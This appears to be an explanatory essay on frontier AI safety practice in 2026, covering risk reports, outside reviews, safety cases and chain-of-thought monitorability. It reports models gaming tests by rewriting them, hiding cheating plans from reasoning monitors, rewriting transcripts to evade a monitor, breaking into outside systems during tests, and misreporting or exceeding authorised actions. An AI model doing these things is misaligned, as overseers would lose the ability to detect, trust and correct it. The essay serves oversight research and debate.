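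Alexander has since suggested a way for employees to stay and still apply pressure. In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that top researchers are so hard to replace that a dozen could make a company negotiate by threatening to walk out. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to strike if either company built a model whose design made it harder to monitor. Agreements among employees get less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, though Alexander admits this one might be borderline legal and would not bind Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Staff may also have little time to try it, because AI could start to make them replaceable as soon as 2027.

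### Leave, pause, ban or shut down

The demand that staff leave is the easiest of these to meet, because each person can act alone. But departures do not stop the race by themselves, since the company can continue with the staff who remain.

A pause needs agreement between companies, and eventually between countries. Coxon thinks the attack on Hugging Face made it more viable for American companies to agree to limit their pace. But The Straits Times reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to move ahead at full speed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". A pause also needs a rule for when it ends. If it ends on a fixed date and nobody has learned to align stronger models by then, the companies will face the same problem as before.

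Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Bengio proposed a more conditional rule in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy, and they would need licences and liability insurance. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, this rule would in effect ban it until somebody does.

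Bengio doubts that governments will regulate enough in time, even though the companies ask them to. Wiblin's account of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating gives this doubt some support. Under the bill, the US government could halt a model's training only by persuading a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose the power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

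A company can shut itself down without anyone else's agreement. The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* asks any one of the frontier companies to do this and announce that it does not want to be responsible for killing everyone. The essay concedes that this probably would not lead directly to good regulation, but argues that governments and rivals would find the signal hard to ignore. A commenter objected that unless the company was OpenAI or Anthropic, most people would take the announcement as an excuse for a failing business. As a less drastic option, the essay proposes that the company stop building stronger models and spend all its money on safety research and international coordination.

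## The companies' case for carrying on with stronger safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic accept that AI could become catastrophically dangerous, and both have held models back for that reason. But they think it is better to keep building models and improve the safeguards alongside them than to stop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* concluded in February 2026 that the company's continued development of AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because it keeps Anthropic in a position to do useful things. OpenAI wrote of frontier models in November 2026 that "our ability to understand, align, and secure them must stay ahead" of what they can do.

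The companies broadly argue that safety researchers need the strongest models to work on, and that because somebody is going to lead the field, it is better for the leader to be careful. They also argue that today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so there is still time to learn, and that several safeguards used together can still provide protection when one fails.

### Why they want to stay at the frontier

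Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, in which case people who study weaker ones will miss it. Strong models are also useful for safety work. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its own containment to find gaps. The company expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

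This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the strongest existing models, but a weaker reason to build stronger ones, because a company could stop at its present model and study it for years. The companies would answer that their rivals would not stop and the research would soon be about outdated models. So the case depends heavily on the benefits of having a careful company in the lead.

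Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone else by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. In a reply reprinted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he told Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who investigates the companies, that this pressure is "hugely more effective" if the company setting the example is "at the frontier".

Amodei's best example is the Mythos class of models. Anthropic first had such models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only selected partners could use them, for defensive work. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of its lead of several months this way, but that the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems. He also mentions biological safeguards so strict that rivals advertise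 their own models as more permissive.

A less careful leader might well have made different choices. But holding back a release does not necessarily slow a company down, because its own staff can keep using the model. Anthropic has no plans to release the model it calls Model 2, for example, but its staff use it heavily. There is also a danger that several companies each see themselves as the careful one and so race to stay ahead of the others. Calvin criticised Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

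### Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment is low

The companies' claim about today's models is the easiest part of their case to examine, because Anthropic has explained its reasoning in detail. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of July 15. The section on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable Model 2.

Anthropic considers eight ways a model with powerful access inside an organisation could misuse that access and make a later catastrophe more likely. The model could deliberately do poor safety research, either in general or on particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code or training data that help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself out of the company, or set up a rogue deployment of agents that run inside the company without human knowledge or permission. It could also interfere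 with research at another AI developer or with decisions in a major government.

To estimate the total risk, Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds. Some misalignment is known, such as the tendency of its models to overstep their instructions to finish a task. The unknown kind may be pervasive, which means it would affect behaviour across many situations, or context-dependent, which means it would appear only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, Anthropic uses the same formula:

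risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

It does not put precise numbers into the formula. Instead, it argues that at least one factor is small in every case.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's main claims |
|---|---|
| Known | The expected harm is low, and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | It is very unlikely to exist, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
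| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | The expected harm is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this, and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe |

Anthropic also argues that its eight pathways cover the threats well enough, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

Nearly all of Anthropic's case depends on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could plan and act against its overseers without leaving signs they would notice. In Anthropic's tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their chain of thought and at disguising their actions. If the claim is right, Anthropic can treat the absence of signs of serious misalignment as evidence that there is none.

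An example with invented numbers shows how much this claim matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has hidden, pervasive misalignment, a 10% chance that such a model would try to do something catastrophic, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would stop it. The risk is then 0.1%. If the model is good at hiding what it does, testers could more easily have missed the misalignment, so the chance of misalignment might be 10%, and the safeguards might work only 10% of the time. The risk is then 0.9%, nine times as high, even though the chance that a misaligned model would attempt a catastrophe is still 10%. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

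### How much the safeguards would catch

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably have to make many harmful attempts before it did serious damage, and that monitoring would catch at least one of them. A monitor with an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt has about a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts. But if all 30 exploit the same blind spot, the chance could be close to zero.

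Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem, pointing out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that for months the company failed to notice that models could reach the internet during cybersecurity tests and had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found the first three break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company began that search by scanning about 141,000 records of test runs. It missed another set that also involved internet access, and it did not find a fourth break-in, which had happened in January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The models' instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, so these cases provide little evidence about whether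 a model would knowingly attack its developer, though they provide more evidence about how long an incident can go unnoticed.

A seven-month delay matters more for some threats than for others. Staff who discover late that a model has quietly spoiled some safety research can repeat the work, but they cannot easily recover a copy of the model that has left the company. Anthropic therefore treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and argues that it would probably detect and contain the irreversible ones too. Mowshowitz finds that argument unconvincing and sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm.

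Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in its argument. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it thinks. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, and Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests without making them better aligned.

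Anthropic's claims about naturally arising misalignment alone would support a rating of "very low", close to its February rating. The company chose "low" because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents.

The rating also covers less than it seems to. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes settings as part of this threat, but the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz objects that much of the harm in OpenAI's July incident was incidental to what the models were trying to do. He also doubts that an argument about eight pathways can cover dangers outside them. A company's success against eight dangers it has prepared for is a poor guide to how it would handle a ninth.

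The basis for the reassurance has also been changing. In February, one of Anthropic's main claims was that its best model had limited abilities on long software tasks. By August this was no longer a main claim, and Anthropic relied more on the models' inability to hide what they do. That inability may not last either, given Mythos 5.1's unusual control over what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic still rated the misalignment risk "low" when it released Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

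### METR's review

Evaluators at METR examined the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but had little means of checking its evidence. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR says it made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

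According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR considers the methodology questionable but the risk low. This supports the company's conclusion about its current models but offers little support for the process used to reach it.

METR had given a similar verdict in May on another part of the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research as "very low". METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this rating, and said it would probably have disagreed with it on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the rating, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release suggested that the model could not automate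 research in any key field.

A weak argument can still have a true conclusion, and both times METR thought the conclusion was true. But a risk report also has to show when the risk is no longer low. If Anthropic's next model were dangerous, an equally weak argument might again lead to a rating of "low", and outsiders might not have enough evidence of their own to correct it.

Better access for outside reviewers helps with this. For its November assessment of automated research, METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive other internal Anthropic data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although Anthropic had said they had not.

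### OpenAI's staged reviews and safety cases

OpenAI puts more emphasis on making sure that no single failure is disastrous than on showing that its models are well behaved. The safeguards it relies on change as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. In research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Once staff or customers give the model access to real systems, a sandbox protects less, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and controls built into the product. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

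Stronger safeguards are expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In August 2026 it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

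The reviews are supposed to rest on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given use of a model is safe enough, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. The developer has to show why the model is safe, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead. OpenAI's guidelines, which Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, cover roughly the following:

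- how staff check the training tasks and graders, and how they keep the chain of thought out of the scoring
- how they measure alignment, including whether the model recognises or games the tests
- how they contain and monitor the model, and how they can pause training or go back to an earlier version
- which risks remain, and what colleagues who object think could go wrong
- who approves the work, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist
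- how the company will investigate incidents and report them publicly

At OpenAI, every research job that runs agents must have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A central service called Control Room gives the job an identification number, which the system that runs the models checks whenever the job requests output. If someone orders the job to stop, Control Room refuses its later requests, so a researcher cannot keep an agent running just by ignoring the order. If Control Room breaks down, every job's requests are refused.

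The quality of the safety case matters more than whether one exists. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because models develop unexpected properties at each new level of ability. Nobody can yet calculate whether a model will deceive its users the way engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear. The people who decide are also mostly inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

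OpenAI has shown that bad test results can stop a release. In autumn 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Mowshowitz praised the decision. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and it hoped to train the cancelled model's base further. Cancelling a model that was years ahead of its rivals would be much harder.

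Mowshowitz thinks that fully carrying out OpenAI's list would greatly improve present practice but would not make a sufficiently advanced AI safe. He would also like OpenAI to treat any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it. A company that counts only successful breaches learns that its last layer of safeguards held, but may overlook how often the model got past the others.

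### Are the fears exaggerated or self-serving?

Some people think the companies and their critics both overstate the danger. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, writes in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026) that he has seen no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He thinks the incidents of 2026 happened because companies train models to score well on crude measures, which encourages cheating. He recommends narrower systems for particular jobs. He also points out that the people who run AI companies have become enormously rich and powerful, and that their interests differ from those of most workers.

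Others suspect the companies' motives. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that favor the company. Large developers can afford audits and safety teams that might ruin a smaller rival. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Blaze, calls the fears "manufactured" and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent, citing personal ties and a shared background in the effective altruism movement.

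Suspicion about the companies' motives is reasonable, and the limits on state powers in Anthropic's draft bill give it some support, but self-interest does not explain everything. Amodei has argued for letting the government block releases, including Anthropic's own. METR has publicly said that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, which a reviewer under the company's control would not do. David Robinson, who quit OpenAI over its approach to safety, is not mainly worried about extinction, according to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

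Acemoglu's objection is harder to answer because he accepts that the models misbehave. If he is right, better training and monitoring should make such incidents rarer even as models become more capable. The record so far is too short to tell whether that will happen or whether, as the critics argue, more capable models will find new ways to misbehave faster than companies can correct the old ones.

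### What the companies concede

The companies now accept many of the specific criticisms. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that for eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* presents this as more serious than the change in the misalignment rating.

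In his reply to Calvin, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled several things better. One was a letter telling Congress that the break-ins during testing were best understood as the result of a configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Amodei also accepted criticism of the draft bill and the remark about second place.

Amodei did not accept that Anthropic should give up its position at the frontier. He also defended the company's decision to drop its commitment to pause development it could not make safe, saying Anthropic needs the flexibility. Without the commitment, though, the public has to trust Anthropic to decide when its safeguards are no longer good enough.

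## Does scoring a model's reasoning teach it to hide its reasoning?

The companies base their assurances partly on being able to read their models' reasoning. If training teaches a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, a monitor may fail to detect that the model still misbehaves.

OpenAI produced this effect in an experiment it published in March 2025. Since then, both companies have found that they had accidentally scored their models' reasoning. The pressure was much weaker than in the experiment, and nobody has shown clearly whether it did any damage.

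### How a penalty can teach silence

Consider again a model that has to repair a program until it passes its tests. Suppose it earns 1 point if the tests pass, an honest repair works 30% of the time, and rewriting the tests always works. If the score depends only on the tests, cheating earns 1 point whether or not the model first writes down its plan to cheat. Training then encourages cheating but gives the model no reason to leave the plan out of its chain of thought, so anyone who reads the reasoning can see it.

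Now suppose the company tries to stop the cheating by subtracting 1 point whenever a monitor reads a plan to cheat.

| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

Open cheating now scores worst, so the model does less of it. This can be a real improvement at first, because a model that nearly always writes down its plan before cheating will lose the point nearly every time, and honest repairs will score better. But occasionally the model will cheat after writing something harmless about tidying up the test files. That attempt earns the full point, so training makes similar attempts more likely, until the model cheats regularly while its reasoning looks clean.

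A model can learn to hide its reasoning without intending to deceive anyone. The penalty depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, so the model can avoid it by writing something else and still cheat. A monitor that also recognised cheating in the code would catch this, but a company that could always detect cheating that way would have little need to read the reasoning.

Developers can also penalize reasoning by accident. If a programming error sends the reasoning to a grader that should judge only the final answer, the grader may lower the score because something in the reasoning looks suspicious.

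### Mowshowitz's rule and the experiment behind it

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposes that companies train a model only on its output, not on the method it uses to produce that output or on the results of techniques people use to inspect that method. People need these techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving, and a model trained against them will learn to defeat them. The rule covers any such technique, including tools that read a model's internal activity directly.

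Mowshowitz was responding to the paper in which OpenAI's researchers found that a frontier reasoning model often cheated on realistic coding tasks, for example by ending a program before the tests could run. A monitor model that read the chain of thought detected this far more accurately than one that saw only the actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training score and compared the resulting agent with one trained without it.

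Early in training, the penalty helped: the agent became more capable and cheated no more than the unpenalised agent. Later, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat. The researchers also used a simpler task, designed so that they could always tell when an agent cheated. On that task, the penalised agent cheated less than the unpenalised one but still fairly often, and its cheating did not set off the monitor. Without that independent check, nobody could have told that the agent was misaligned.

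The researchers also tried using the monitor only after training, to reject suspicious attempts, but according to Mowshowitz this did not help much. They recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models, even though such pressure can slightly improve performance.

This is good evidence that a direct and sustained penalty can hide misbehaviour without ending it, but it does not show how little pressure is enough to do so. The monitor was also fixed, which probably made it easier for the agent to learn to fool it. Even without such a penalty, a model's reasoning may not reveal its misbehaviour. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that developers would probably do better not to train against the reasoning, but he warned that a sufficiently smart deceptive model could still leave its deception out of what it writes.

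The strict version of the rule is also hard to follow. If staff read the chain of thought, find a model exploiting a flaw in a training task, and fix the task, they remove a hack the model wrote about. Any hacks it did not write about still earn points. Over many fixes, this could favour models that cheat without writing about it. OpenAI raised this possibility about its own work but had found no evidence of it.

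Anthropic tries to limit the problem by separating what it observes from what it trains on. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the procedure. When monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it, try out fixes against that test, and train the model on material different from the test. The original monitoring is never used to score the model during training, so it should still show whether the fix worked.

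### Later tests

The same report describes a test that resembles the 2025 experiment but involves no training. Anthropic took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to detect the hacking. With one try, the model reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still rated every hack as severe. When the model had up to 50 tries and could learn from the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks rated below severe.

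Repeated feedback from the monitor seems to have been the deciding factor, and training against a monitor would provide a lot of that feedback. Anthropic considers the 50-try version an unrealistically hard test of the monitor because the company does not train against the monitor.

The closest thing to a failed replication is OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT is short for chain of thought, and RL for reinforcement learning). It reports that a new automated scan found graders reading the reasoning in some training runs, despite a company policy against this, which OpenAI has kept. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, two "mini" models and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

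OpenAI showed its evidence to outsiders before publishing. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. Graders given the reasoning disagreed with graders not given it about as often as two graders without the reasoning disagreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found that its monitorability score was unaffected.

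OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any released model, but it did not change the properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the accident had caused. The remaining worry is about rare but important thoughts. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen in only 15 of every million training episodes (the reviewer wrote 150, apparently a multiplication error). Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change.

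The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind. Even then, a harmful action would probably still show up in the model's reasoning while the model carried it out, so monitoring would still work. But OpenAI would have lost evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on this model's output could inherit the problem.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) complicates the rule in a different way. It describes a form of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about what the model then does, measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. The score doesn't depend on a monitor or on anyone labelling behaviour as good or bad. The method made models easier to monitor after their reasoning had become compressed or evasive, and could make them easier to monitor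 than they were originally.

This breaks the rule that companies should train only on outputs, but is consistent with the reason for it. In the rewritten-tests example, the model would score better for reasoning that made its cheating predictable than for reasoning that sounded innocent. The result suggests that the danger comes from rewarding reasoning for looking good, and that some other ways of training reasoning might be safe. It is too early to rely on this, though, because *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or pressure to evade monitors, carry over to other monitors and kinds of misbehaviour, or be compatible with short reasoning.

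### Anthropic's accidents

In December 2025, Anthropic revised its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Four months later, in its risk report on Mythos Preview, the company disclosed that it had trained on the chain of thought by mistake.

According to Anthropic, a technical error gave the code that calculates the training score access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which score a response by predicting how much people would like it. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

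Nobody intended to punish suspicious reasoning, so the pressure was probably much weaker than in OpenAI's experiment. Anthropic does not know whether the pressure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason without writing or to keep secrets.

There had been at least two earlier cases. Redwood Research, drawing on the Opus 4.6 system card, describes a separate error that exposed that model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The other case, involving Claude Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clearing this up in a pilot risk report.

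Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after discovering the small Opus 4.6 error, at least enough to prevent another exposure of the reasoning. Instead, the larger error went unnoticed through the training of three models.

Correcting the code may not undo all the effects. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Anthropic says that some models far back in this chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A new model could therefore inherit this habit from one retired long ago.

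Two measurements of Mythos Preview are consistent with its reasoning having become less open. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down, according to tools that read its internal activity. But Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, so neither result shows that the accident was to blame.

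### What an audit would have caught

Redwood Research suggests a cheap check that would probably have found the larger error: take 100 random samples of exactly what the graders receive, and look for any reasoning in them. If 8% of episodes are faulty, each sample has a 92% chance of looking normal. The chance that at least one of the 100 shows the fault is

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%.

An auditor who checks 100 samples has only about a 1% chance (1 − 0.9999^100) of finding the smaller Opus 4.6 fault, which has a rate of 0.01%. A 95% chance would require roughly 30,000 samples.

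These figures assume that the auditor samples independently and at random from the whole training run, and recognises the fault every time it appears. An auditor who overlooked half the exposures would still have a 98% chance of catching the 8% fault. But one who did not know that graders should never see the reasoning might overlook them all. The confusion over Opus 4 makes this a realistic worry, and Redwood suspects that miscommunication may have continued.

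Where the auditor looks also matters. If all the exposures in the smaller case had fallen within the last 1% of training, an auditor who drew 100 samples from that part alone would have had about a 63% chance of catching one. Redwood recommends giving extra attention to the end of training because it may have more influence on the finished model.

A company also may not have a representative sample of a model's training tasks before training begins, so an audit might have come too late for Opus 4.6 but in time for Mythos Preview.

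A program can search for rare faults more easily than a person can. It takes records of training episodes, changes only the reasoning, and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning must be reaching the grader. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the large error in the earlier models would have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's estimates, but even ten times as much work would be small for a frontier company.

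Outsiders can easily miss these faults. Redwood's article on Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring, citing how openly those models wrote about misbehaving. OpenAI's own scan then found that reasoning had been scored during the training of several of its released models.

### Did the accidents do much harm?

A defender of Anthropic could reply that its safety argument did not depend much on readable reasoning. In the April report, Anthropic said it had little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons. It relied on the narrower claim that Mythos Preview could not reliably hide reasoning that needs many steps. For example, the model did just as well on maths problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was probably not hiding information in the exact wording.

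Redwood Research partly accepts this reply. It does not regard the accidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because it thinks the company takes more care over the parts of its safety plan that matter most. But the reply was weaker by August, when Anthropic's case rested mainly on its models being bad at covert action, which is the ability Anthropic thinks the error may have affected.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood has another reason to doubt that the accidents did most of the damage. He guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but mostly through indirect effects. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer and does not distinguish strongly between them, so if training discourages a certain kind of remark in answers, the model may stop making it in its reasoning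 too. Claude also does some of its thinking in the answer, where scoring can affect it directly.

According to Redwood Research, research has found this kind of spread from answers to reasoning, and companies cannot avoid it just by hiding the reasoning from graders. Greenblatt thinks such pressure mostly makes a model less inclined to write down its thoughts when it doesn't need to, and does little to help it do difficult tasks without written reasoning. If he is right, monitors will still catch complicated plans but will more often miss simple misbehaviour.

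Mowshowitz gives the accidents more weight. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, he notes that Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and suggests that Anthropic's accidental training may be the reason. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to retrain one of the affected models without the error and compare the two versions, which would be very expensive.

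Redwood's review of OpenAI's disclosure concludes that activists and company staff should not focus too much on this one practice, because preventing it may not be enough to keep models monitorable. This caution is reasonable, but the repeated errors are worrying whatever their effect on the models. Two leading companies broke a rule they considered important, for several models in a row, without noticing. If they make a similar mistake with a much more dangerous model, they may not be able to correct it. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as AI takes over more of the development work.

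### What it costs to leave the reasoning alone

Companies can keep graders from seeing the chain of thought with little effort, but they also have to give up some useful things to keep the reasoning readable.

In process supervision, a grader rewards each good step of a model's reasoning instead of only the result. If a model reaches the right answer to a maths problem by a faulty argument, process supervision would correct the argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) acknowledges that this method might improve safety, and that future research could show it to be the right choice even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor.

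Keeping a model's reasoning easy to monitor also costs money. Long chains of thought take more computing power, so companies want to shorten them, but shorter reasoning generally gives a monitor less to read. Mowshowitz thinks companies should be willing to pay a lot for reasoning they can monitor, even for selfish reasons, because customers can use a model for more important work if they can trust it.

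Companies also have to keep the raw reasoning from the public. Users like to see it, but a company that displays it will want it to be polite and safe, and will be tempted to train the model to make it so. Pachocki (2026, *An Alien Mind*) writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect the reasoning from this pressure, and partly to stop others from copying the model by training on its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum also does not recommend publishing raw reasoning.

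Keeping a model's chain of thought secret makes outside checking harder. When Apollo Research evaluated GPT-6 Astra, it had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison because it couldn't see the chain of thought of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could give such evaluators private access without exposing the reasoning to public pressure.

The largest loss of readable reasoning may come from how models are designed. Today's standard designs cannot do long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. A design that could do so internally might be faster or more capable, but nobody could read its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, other things being equal, companies prefer designs that need a written chain of thought until they have equally good ways to look inside a model.

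A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable can lose ground to its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2025 that companies would eventually have to choose between readable reasoning and keeping up, and that most would choose to keep up unless they coordinated. OpenAI has already taken a small step away from readable reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking internally. OpenAI believes this has only minimally affected how well the model can be monitored, but Mowshowitz fears that rivals will see it as permission to go further.

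### How companies measure monitorability

OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability tests in December 2025. In each one, a model does a task and a second model, acting as the monitor, has to answer a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds:

- **Interventions.** The testers change something, for example by giving the model a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether this affected the answer.
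- **Processes.** The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to work out which steps it took.
- **Outcomes.** The testers can establish independently whether the model did something, such as cheat on a coding task, and the monitor has to detect it.

The score penalizes both misses and false alarms. It is essentially the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest attempts scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

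OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that longer reasoning made monitoring easier. It also found that reading the reasoning worked far better than watching only actions and answers. OpenAI has since published much of the test material so that other developers can report comparable results, though some of the tests use private data.

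OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its reasoning on request. Testers give it an ordinary problem and an odd instruction for its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot follow such instructions would probably also struggle to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. OpenAI first reported this score for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. At the time, OpenAI found that models were bad at controlling their reasoning even when told they were being monitored, and that further training tended to make them worse.

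GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, testers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer.

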